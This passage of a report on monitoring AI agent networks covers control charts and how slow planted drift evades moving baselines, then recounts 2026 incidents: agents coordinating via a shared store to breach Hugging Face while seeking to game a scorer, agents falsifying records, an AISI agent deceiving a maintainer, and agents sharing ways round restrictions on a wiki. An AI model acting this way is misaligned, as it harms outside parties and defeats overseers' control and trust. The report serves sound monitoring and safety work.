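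Averaging the streams works better when a change affects every agent. The average of 200 independent streams has a standard deviation about 14 times smaller than a single stream's, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in every agent moves the average by 1.4 of its own standard deviations. But if one agent shifts by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.07 of its own, so the firm also needs charts for individual agents. In practice the streams are rarely independent. If dozens of charts raise alarms in the same hour, a shared cause such as a model update is more likely than dozens of separate discoveries.

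The constants are also correct only if the operator knows the true baseline. If the estimated standard deviation is 10% too low, a false alarm occurs about every 195 readings instead of every 465. The textbook chapter recommends a method by Gandy and Kvaløy that widens the limits enough to give a 90% probability that the interval between false alarms is at least as long as intended. This slows detection only slightly. Comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks prevents many of the false alarms caused by daily and weekly cycles.

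An operator can make the chart more sensitive when a change is most likely, such as just after an update, by starting both sums at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

### Charts for agents that keep learning

Agents with memory may drift away from any baseline simply by learning. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a chart for whole networks that allows for this. It uses only the agents' answers:

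1. Monitoring software asks every agent the same questions at regular intervals.
2. As in Clio, a model converts each answer into a list of numbers.
3. The software calculates how far apart the answers are for every pair of agents, and for each agent at different times.
4. A method called multidimensional scaling turns each agent at each time into a point in a space with few dimensions, and keeps the distances as accurate as possible. Agents that answer alike end up close together.
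5. The software compares the whole cloud of points at each time with the clouds at other times and repeats the scaling, so that each moment becomes a single point.

In the experiments, this last space had one dimension, so a single number described the state of the network and could be plotted on a Shewhart chart.

Helm and colleagues simulated five agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Of 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed over time, like the answer to "What is the weather today?" Each agent began with a fifth of the answers and had to learn the rest from the others. Agents that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that kept learning did much better, but their answers drifted, so a fixed baseline taken from rounds 100 to 300 caused repeated false alarms. A moving baseline, recalculated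 from the latest 200 rounds, avoided most of them.

The researchers then made one agent give a planted phrase instead of its real answers, starting in round 400 and rising to 75% of the time. When the rise took 10 rounds, the moving-baseline chart clearly detected it. When the rise took 800 rounds, the chart mostly missed it because its limits moved along with the agents' behavior. Meanwhile, the other agents slowly became less accurate and did not recover.

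A moving baseline misses slow changes because it moves with them. If readings drift upwards by 0.001 standard deviations an hour, each one is only about 0.1 standard deviations above the average of the previous 200. After 5,000 hours, or about seven months, the total drift is five standard deviations, but the chance of an alarm has hardly changed. A cumulative-sum chart with a fixed baseline would almost certainly raise an alarm within the first 1,000 hours. With a moving baseline, a cumulative-sum chart has the same weakness as a Shewhart chart, although an attacker would have to time the change differently to avoid detection. Helm and colleagues suggest that using both charts might leave an attacker fewer options.

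They also simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents, with a simple program in place of the language model. In one case, 100 planted agents (0.1% of the network) spread their phrase to 57% of the others without raising the alarm rate above that of a clean network. In another set of runs, with fewer questions, a single planted agent reached every other agent. Alarms in the larger networks in those runs were 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent as normal, an increase that an operator could easily overlook.

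Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and detect every slow attack. Their proof covers only moving baselines and assumes that normal readings are independent and stable, which they acknowledge was not true even in their simulation. The dilemma is less severe when looking for new capabilities, because legitimate learning can also produce them, so an alarm from a fixed baseline may be worth investigating even if no agent is hostile. It is reasonable to use a moving baseline for sudden changes and a fixed one for slow changes, and to reset the fixed one only after someone has explained the drift.

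The method is not ready for routine use. The software placed the points using data from the whole simulation, including later rounds that a live monitor would not yet have. The chart also does not show which agent is responsible for a change, and it measures changes in answers, not in what agents can do with tools.

### Measuring coordination

A control chart cannot show whether agents are coordinating or merely changing at the same time. Riedl, whose number-guessing experiment appeared earlier as evidence of synergy, developed tests for this. One calculates

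S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − [I(X_{1,t}; V_{t+1}) + … + I(X_{n,t}; V_{t+1})].

V is the group's result, such as how far its total is from the target, and X₁ to Xₙ are the individual agents' contributions. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive when the group's present result gives more information about its next result than the sum of what each agent's contribution gives separately.

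Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, apparently at random, but their choices match only in alternate rounds. An observer who knows whether they match now can predict whether they will match next time, which is one bit of information. Either agent's choice alone gives no information about this, so S is 1. Now suppose both agents alternate between 0 and 1 together, and the group's result is their shared number. Each agent's choice alone perfectly predicts the next result, so S is 1 − 2, or −1. A negative score therefore does not rule out coordination, because the agents may all be doing the same thing.

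Short records can also make unrelated agents look coordinated. Another of Riedl's tests measures how well two agents' current choices, each classed as high or low, predict their next pair of choices. With 20 rounds of data, the test would show roughly 0.3 bits of predictive information even for unrelated agents. Riedl corrects for this bias and compares the real score with scores from data scrambled in two ways. One mixes up the agents' identities, and the other shifts their records in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's own pattern over time but breaks any link between them.

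Small changes to the agents' instructions clearly affected their behavior. Giving each agent a personality produced stable differences between agents. When they were also told to think about what the others might do, they complemented one another in pursuing the target. An operator who sees coordination rise should therefore check for edited instructions as well as new models.

Riedl's experiments do not show that these tests work on deployed agents. In the game, each agent produces one number per round and the group has one numerical goal. Deployed agents write text, act at irregular times, and join or leave the network. An analyst would have to choose how to represent all this as numbers, and the result might depend on that choice.

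### Early-warning signals

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In 2009, Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed signs of this slowing in systems such as ecosystems, the climate and financial markets. One sign is rising autocorrelation, which means that each reading resembles the previous one more closely. A simple model is

x_{t+1} = a x_t + noise,

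where x is the distance from the normal level and a is the autocorrelation. If a is 0.5, half of a disturbance has gone by the next reading. If a is 0.9, this takes between six and seven readings, and the variance is about four times as high.

The earlier model of conventions has a tipping point of this kind. While a new convention is rare, its share of agents shrinks at a rate proportional to the tipping point c. If c gradually fell from 25% to 5%, perhaps because agents became easier to persuade, a small group using the new convention would take five times as long to disappear. Before one took over, an operator might notice that new conventions were lasting longer. But the operator would get no such warning if someone added a large group of committed agents at once or installed a new tool overnight.

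The signal also takes time to measure. An autocorrelation of 0.5 estimated from 100 readings has a standard error of about 0.09, so even a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 between two sets of 100 readings could be chance. With hourly readings, each set takes about four days to collect. Scheffer and colleagues' evidence does not come from AI agents, so it does not show that the method works for them. Operators can easily calculate autocorrelation from readings they already have, but a sudden change could still come without a rise in autocorrelation.

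### What to check after an alarm

An alarm shows only that a measurement has changed. The rise from 40% to 46% in the worked example could have any of several causes. It makes sense to start with explanations that an investigator can test from existing records, then move on to those that require new experiments.

A sudden change in results may come from a change in the metric. To check, the investigator can score old work with the current method and new work with the old one. A change in the mix of tasks can also shift the results. If agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, an equal mix gives a success rate of 40%. If easy tasks rise to 65% of the total, the rate becomes 46% even though no agent has improved. Comparing success rates separately for easy and hard tasks would reveal this.

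If the metric is sound, the next possibility is a new model version. The investigator reruns the same tasks with the previous checkpoint, then separately with the previous harness, instructions and tools. A firm that rents its model may no longer have access to the old version, which is a good reason to run a fixed set of tests every day and keep the answers. A gain from a new model is a real improvement in the individual agents, but it doesn't come from their interaction in the network.

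More computation can produce the same rise without a new model. Suppose 60% of tasks fail and a harness starts retrying a quarter of those failures, or 15% of all tasks. If 40% of the retries succeed, overall success rises by 6 points, from 40% to 46%. Evaluators can test this explanation by rerunning the tasks with the old limits on tokens, time and attempts.

The agents may also have found the answers, either in a shared folder where one agent had saved its solutions or on a public website where the tasks had appeared. Searching the file logs may reveal the source, but a better test is to give the agents new tasks of the same difficulty, or old tasks with details altered so that the answer changes. If success returns to 40% on these, the agents had learned particular answers and not a general skill. Investigators should also read some of the successful attempts as well as count them, because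 an agent can succeed the way GPT-5.6 Sol did for METR, by extracting an expected answer from source code.

### Moltbook and the people behind the accounts

People may also be directing the agents or writing in their place. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents there had apparently founded a religion based on crustaceans, published manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language. Many observers took this as evidence of emergent machine intelligence. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) notes that a security flaw let people post as any agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

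Li tried to distinguish human influence from autonomous activity by the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, usually every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. Someone who prompts an agent directly disturbs this rhythm. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the time between each account's posts, and classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

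Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Four other accounts posted with split-second coordination and wrote 32% of all comments.

A 44-hour shutdown provided a partial check, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li gives 36.9% for all accounts, which does not match the 54.8% in the main classification, but 87.7% is well above both. This is good evidence that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but it does not show that those owners wrote or requested the posts.

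Irregular timing can have other causes. An autonomous agent that posts at random on one in five of its wake-ups would have a coefficient of 0.89 and count as mixed. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks would score 0, but a single 48-hour gap caused by the shutdown would raise its score to 1.1, in the human-influenced range, so analysts have to exclude such gaps. Li also compared timing with promotional language and the characteristics of owners' accounts. A relationship with either might have confirmed the classification, but Li found none and concludes that these signals capture different kinds of human influence. That may be right, but without such confirmation the classification depends heavily on the shutdown.

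*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It estimates that people steered only 15–20% of active posters to some degree and that most of the rest were fully autonomous. The estimate relies on posting patterns and on what owners disclosed in profiles, so it would miss owners who hid their involvement. It also excludes the 58% of posts that were automated spam. The share of human influence on Moltbook remains unknown.

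Part of the disagreement is about what counts as human influence. A person can write a post, tell an agent to write it, or write the files that set the agent's personality and goals months earlier. *When Agents Talk* (2026) stresses these files and describes Moltbook's agents as closer to programmable characters than independent actors. By that standard, almost every agent is under human influence, even if nobody touches it after the first day. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) treats its results as patterns on the site rather than clean evidence about autonomous agents, because some accounts may have the same owner and some may be people imitating agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. That rate implies automation, but a person could still have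 chosen the message.

An investigator's best evidence is a log of every instruction that owners gave their agents. Without one, the investigator can try to reproduce the behaviour with copies of the agents in an environment that no outsider can reach. Size alone is a poor sign of a collective ability. On Moltbook, 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, so there was little of the back-and-forth that joint work usually requires.

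### Behaviour that training put there

Agents may behave alike because they had the same training, not because they influenced one another. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, for example, agents gave their code matching names, and an observer who saw only the names might have inferred that the agents had agreed on them. Models are also trained on a great deal of fiction about machines that form societies, which may explain some of what they write on a forum for machines.

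To test whether contact between agents created a behaviour, an investigator can start new copies of the agents with empty memories, keep them apart and give each the same situation. If they show the behaviour at once, contact did not create it. Changing the names and setting of a familiar game helps show whether a model is following a pattern from its training text. An ability that came from training can still be dangerous, and the operator should expect it wherever the same model is in use.

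### Repeating the task without communication

If none of these explanations accounts for the change, the investigator can test the network by repeating the task with all communication between agents blocked, including messages and shared files, calendars and memories. Both versions need the same models, tools, information and total tokens, so agents that no longer use tokens on messages can use them on the task. To claim a collective capability, the investigator also has to run the single agent from the equal-budget comparison. Under the criterion Tomašev and colleagues propose, the network must routinely succeed where single agents fail.

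A further version tests whether the content of the messages matters. The agents receive the same number of messages, but from a group that worked on an unrelated task. If they do as well as the normal group, the useful information did not come from the messages.

Agents may also remember what they learned before the investigator cut the links, so the test is worth running twice, once with memories and files saved before the change and once with those saved after it. The figures in this example are made up.

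| Memories and files at the start | Success with communication | Success without communication |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before the change | 60% | 20% |
| Saved after the change | 62% | 58% |

Here the agents needed one another to develop the technique, but each can now use it alone. To remove the ability, the operator would now have to clear the agents' memories and files as well as disconnect them. If the last figure were 20% instead of 58%, the ability would depend on continuing contact, and disconnecting them would stop it.

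Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If connected agents succeed in 10 of 20 attempts and separated agents in none, chance is a very unlikely explanation. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 40%, the operator needs about 97 runs of each version. For 46% and 40%, the operator needs about 1,070. If the network may be able to cause serious harm, the operator would do better to restrict communication first and then run the full test on a copy of the network.

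Copying works only when one organisation controls all the agents, because a firm on an open network can't save or restart other firms' agents. The firm can instead block a random half of the incoming messages that its own agents could safely miss, then compare results with and without them. This would measure how much its own agents gain from the network, but not what the agents outside the firm can do together. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the missing methods that other controls depend on.

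## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as a test of forecasting and monitoring

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone on a cybersecurity test. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's technical report calls it the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting without authorisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Hugging Face also published its findings, which Fortune (2026) describes.

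OpenAI ran all the agents and kept most of their records, so the case is a better test of forecasting and monitoring than Moltbook, where people could post as agents.

### From a software store to an attack

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string of characters. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all could install software from the same internal store, Artifactory, which did not keep its users' activity separate.

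Many of the tasks were probably impossible, though OpenAI had not intended them to be. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for one another in the store. The main message board started at about 23:00 (all times UTC), when an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them joined only after OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so nobody could have predicted the board's final size from its first night alone.

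Within an hour, one agent had proposed a general way to work out the secret string for any task. OpenAI did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted these strings and received full marks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the scorer to run such a check, so they spent the following days looking for a way around it.

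Agents targeted Hugging Face to look for material about the test. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally made public, and it posted them on the board. At about 04:40 the next day, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, and at about 16:00 another got them to run its commands. Within 13 hours of that, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

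Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Participation was about 20% when the servers first disclosed data. If it took until 16:00 to reach 90%, the share not taking part halved about every 3.8 hours. The rise would then have lasted less than half the time between daily reviews, which makes it a transition as this report defines the term.

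The investigators disagree about the agents' goal. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Fortune reported the same. Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. They used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified the main goal as learning about the scorer for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and the two goals often overlapped. The difference matters for prevention because keeping solutions off the internet would not deter an agent that is trying to study the scorer.

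### Delegation, specialisation and sacrifice

The agents' messages show that they divided the work. Anyone who saw only the number of agents might have mistaken the attack for hundreds of separate attempts. About ten hours after the main board started, its founding agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

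Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to this one coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 15% to 49%, but even the lower figure would mean one agent influenced a large part of the group.

During the attack, agents specialised in different "lanes", and several took on the job of assigning others to them. The group also developed rules, such as posting HOLD or VETO to stop another agent from acting. One agent asked on the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent obeyed. The rules did not always work. An agent with a riskier proposal gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead.

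New conventions spread in a way that fits the earlier account of tipping points. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Agents working on the same task sent messages to its mailbox, and about eight hours after that, a third agent saw a similar mailbox and copied it. By 13 July, the board held about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes. An observer who saw the first attempt fail would have had little reason to expect the practice to spread.

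Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. Scoring begins after an agent has finished, so it cannot observe how its work is scored. Agents running low on budget therefore volunteered to leave behind programs that would report to the board once scoring started. None of the attempts on 10 July seems to have worked, but early the next day one volunteer, with help from about half a dozen others, revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

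In another experiment, an agent volunteered to try restarting its own workspace and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning against repeating the test. The group had learned from a failure that ended the agent's run, whereas the lesson would have been lost if the agent had been working alone.

### Was it beyond a lone agent?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The agents gathered information about the scorer, built solvable versions of many of the impossible test programs, and maintained shared tools for reaching the internet. The investigators would need further experiments to be sure how difficult these milestones were. The agents never achieved their main aim, a general way to get passing scores on impossible tasks, and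 the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The judgement is plausible, but nobody has tested it with an equal-budget comparison, which would give the group's total resources to one agent or to the same number of isolated agents. Outsiders cannot make this comparison now because most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted.

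The experiments in which agents risked their own tasks are the best evidence for a collective capability, but they also depended on memory that persisted after each agent stopped. A single agent that could restart many times and keep its notes might have been able to run the same experiments one after another. That would have taken much longer, and Hugging Face might have noticed before it finished.

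Agents also spread mistakes through the board. They warned newcomers not to look at answers the group had worked out, because they believed the scorer would disqualify anyone who had seen them. An isolated agent that found its answer and submitted it would have done better on the test than the group did. The attack is therefore strong evidence that agents can organise themselves at scale, but weaker evidence that organising helped them achieve their goal.

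The comparison hardly matters for Hugging Face, because it faced hundreds of agents at once and a technique that one of them discovered soon reached the others. Only about 5% of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but one of these reproduced an attack that agents running the research model had developed.

### What the evaluation measured

OpenAI runs tests such as ExploitGym to find the upper limit of a model's cybersecurity skills before deciding what safeguards the model needs. It therefore switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and gave some agents far more computation than its products allow. These conditions are good for revealing what a model can do, but they also made misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could reason. Tests that use the largest plausible budget, as advised earlier, so also need stronger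 containment.

ExploitGym scores whether one agent can exploit one program. It does not measure what agents can do together, or how often an agent leaves its sandbox when it gets stuck. On an impossible task, an agent that gives up and an agent that attacks another company can both score zero. The agents' records of their work contained the information that would have mattered most.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when agents used the harness and instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. The model and its skills stayed the same, so the change was in propensity. This result is reassuring about customers' agents, but tests of the finished product could have missed the behaviour that OpenAI's researchers were exposed to every day.

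The agents' written reasoning supports this interpretation. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

### Warnings since May

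The agents had done almost everything on a smaller scale before. The table shows what happened and who noticed at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes in the store during training, asking other agents for a missing file; one used an exposed Hugging Face credential | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with information from the notes; found six exposed Hugging Face credentials | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
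| 26 June | Took administrator control of the store during an ExploitGym run | Nobody until 5 July |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the administrator access and took the store offline |
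| 8–13 July | Built a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| 19 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. That is fair, although the signs are easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI pieced together much of this history afterwards by searching millions of past runs for behaviour it now knew to look for. But its staff had seen agents using a message board in May and again on 27 June, so the July board should not have surprised them.

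Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover what anyone had predicted, so there is no published forecast to compare with the outcome. By 7 July, when the tests resumed, agents had already set up boards on two versions of the store. OpenAI had rebuilt the store and removed a shared credential, but agents could still use the store, and many would again face impossible tasks. A forecaster could therefore have justified a high probability that agents would set up another board within a week. The first message appeared only about 19 hours after the earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' data had started.

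An attack on another company's servers was harder to predict, because it required several further steps. Suppose a forecaster had given a 90% chance of a new board, then a 70% chance of internet access, a 50% chance that agents would use other people's credentials and a 20% chance that they would break into a company's servers, each assuming the previous step had happened. The chance of all four happening would be about 6%. These figures are invented, but they show how a forecaster could reasonably have considered the attack unlikely and still had good reason to delay the tests.

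### Why the alarms did not prevent it

The alarm worked on 27 June, when a tool detected unusual activity and people found its source. Staff then made the mistake of letting the test continue. A week later, responders repaired the security hole, but OpenAI acknowledges that the incident leaders did not know about the board or understand the significance of agents communicating. They treated the case as a software fault and missed the change in what the agents were doing together.

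A simple count of activity might have given another warning. When OpenAI copied the relevant part of the store on 20 July, it held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files, and an initial inspection suggested that fewer than 5% of the others came from ordinary use. A cumulative-sum chart of new entries per hour would probably have raised an alarm within hours, provided it had a sound baseline. Agents had been writing files to the store since April, so a baseline from June would have made abnormal activity look normal.

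OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI built up this monitoring after it knew what had happened, and it has not published how many false alarms the system raises. Staff must now pause an experiment after a serious alarm unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may matter more than the improved monitoring, because the weak point on 27 June was the decision to continue the experiment.

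Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who, while OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know that they contained an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day only as a customer worried about its own data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the companies made the connection when OpenAI found stolen credentials during its own investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

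The two companies might have found the connection several days sooner if they had been able to match credentials or network addresses automatically. This is a strong practical argument for the shared monitoring described earlier.

Stopping the agents also did not remove the keys and code they had left in the store. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found these and used them to regain administrator access.

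### Was the cooperation spontaneous?

OpenAI had trained the agents to work together, but nobody told them to set up a board, appoint coordinators or attack Hugging Face. According to Understanding AI, the multi-agent training that Noam Brown described also encourages models to pursue goals together.

Brown said this was very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, so messages from other agents interrupted their work, and they seemed to default to working by themselves. In June 2025 he had compared AI systems to cavemen because they lacked cooperation and civilisation. He attributes the change since then mainly to more general and powerful models, and has not explained what else OpenAI did differently.

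OpenAI's report gives more detail about the agents in the attack. OpenAI had trained the internal research model for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other things. Models normally communicate through an official tool during training. In rare cases, agents communicated through improvised channels even when this tool was switched off, and training then rewarded the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

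The research model had also trained during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. When OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, it erased the messages but not anything the model had learned from using them. Training data is the slow route by which capabilities spread. Such learning may explain why a new board appeared so quickly, although the agents also had an obvious reason to ask for help and could see traces of one another in the store.

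Most likely, training produced a general tendency to cooperate and persist, and the particular organisation arose during the test. To separate these causes, OpenAI could run copies of a model with and without multi-agent training in the same sealed environment, with the same impossible tasks. Nobody has published such a comparison. Comparing the two models in the attack is not a substitute, because OpenAI also trains its other leading models to collaborate and has not disclosed how many agents of each kind it launched.

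Forecasts for other networks depend on why the agents cooperated. If cooperation depended mostly on a fault in one store, fixing that fault would make a repeat much less likely. If it came mostly from training, operators should expect similar behaviour wherever such agents can leave messages for one another.

### Agents on a public wiki

A separate case suggests the behaviour was not limited to security tests. The website collusion.wiki documents about 18,000 posts that AI agents made on an old German-language wiki between May and July 2026. People had edited the wiki only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed research questions and could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it.

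According to the public logs, agents first posted lists of useful links on 24 May. They began to coordinate on a large scale on 16 June and made around 13,000 edits over the next seven days. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Many had questions that other agents had already answered, so a post from another agent could be more useful than a search. When an administrator deleted their pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

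The evidence that OpenAI ran the agents is circumstantial. Many called themselves OpenAI agents, and 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Neither fact is conclusive, since anyone can choose a name and Azure has many customers. Visits to the wiki from network addresses registered to OpenAI are better evidence. The analysts believe that OpenAI employees made the first of these visits on 21 June, and the agents almost completely stopped posting a day later. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI found the activity and intervened.

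The analysts also infer that these were internal agents, not a customer's, because of the scale of the activity and the likelihood that OpenAI's commercial safeguards would have blocked some of it. They believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning, and do not know whether the task was part of training or a test. Neither OpenAI's report nor the independent one explicitly mentions the wiki.

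If the attribution is right, OpenAI's staff had seen a large group of agents cooperating without permission more than two weeks before the July board appeared. That would also strengthen the argument that training was an important cause, because the wiki agents had a different kind of task and a different channel. Agents in both groups could benefit from one another's answers, however, so the case does not show that agents would cooperate without that incentive.

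### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The first two visits covered only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators asked for more, and the larger set changed their account considerably. They would have missed important events if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

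The final set was much more complete. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, the investigators could trace 99, with at least reasonable confidence, to an agent whose transcript they had. They estimate that these agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample is also compatible with a share just under 95%, but it makes a large missing group unlikely. Some agents falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, mainly to mislead the automated scorer, and the investigators can't rule out undetected cases.

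No team could have read so much text in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made the coordination look more impressive than it was. Their judgement that the group did things one agent could not is therefore among the findings that most need checking by people or a different model.

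The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The questions left out how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, and outsiders have not verified it. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the independent report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

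The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that, while editing, they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They stand by their conclusions, and their disagreement with OpenAI about the agents' motives suggests some independence.

The two reports also disagree about simpler facts. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. The discrepancy does not change the overall story, but it shows how hard it is to reconstruct even a well-recorded event when AI does most of the reading.

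## Using incident reports to correct forecasts

An incident can show forecasters that one of their assumptions was wrong. To judge how wrong, they also need to know how many times the same incident could have occurred but didn't, because ten incidents in 100 runs should lead to a very different forecast than ten in ten million.

### From an incident to evidence

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the cause was an agent running Mythos 5. The agent was assigned to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, but it also tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the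 agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

AISI then reviewed every run of the same evaluation, including those that had gone as intended, so forecasters can answer most of their questions from its report.

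| Question | AISI's findings |
|---|---|
| What happened? | 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, between 25 and 28 July |
| Which systems were involved? | Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 |
| Under what conditions? | Open internet access, no cybersecurity filters, a hard task and, in some runs, a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible |
| How many comparable runs were there? | 122 runs of seven models, of which 112 had no such actions |

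It is harder to tell whether the incident shows a new capability. Earlier models could probably also open accounts and write persuasive messages. This was the first time AISI had seen an agent use such skills on real people unprompted, which is mainly evidence about propensity. Investigators could check whether the capability is new by telling an earlier model to attempt the same attack in a sealed simulation.

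AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not prove misalignment (a model knowingly acting against its developer's intent), because the model may have had a benign reason. The reason matters for forecasting because a simple filter may stop an agent that misunderstood its task, but an agent that intends to break the rules will look for a way around the filter.

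### Ten runs in 122

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Wilson's formula, which works well for small percentages, gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

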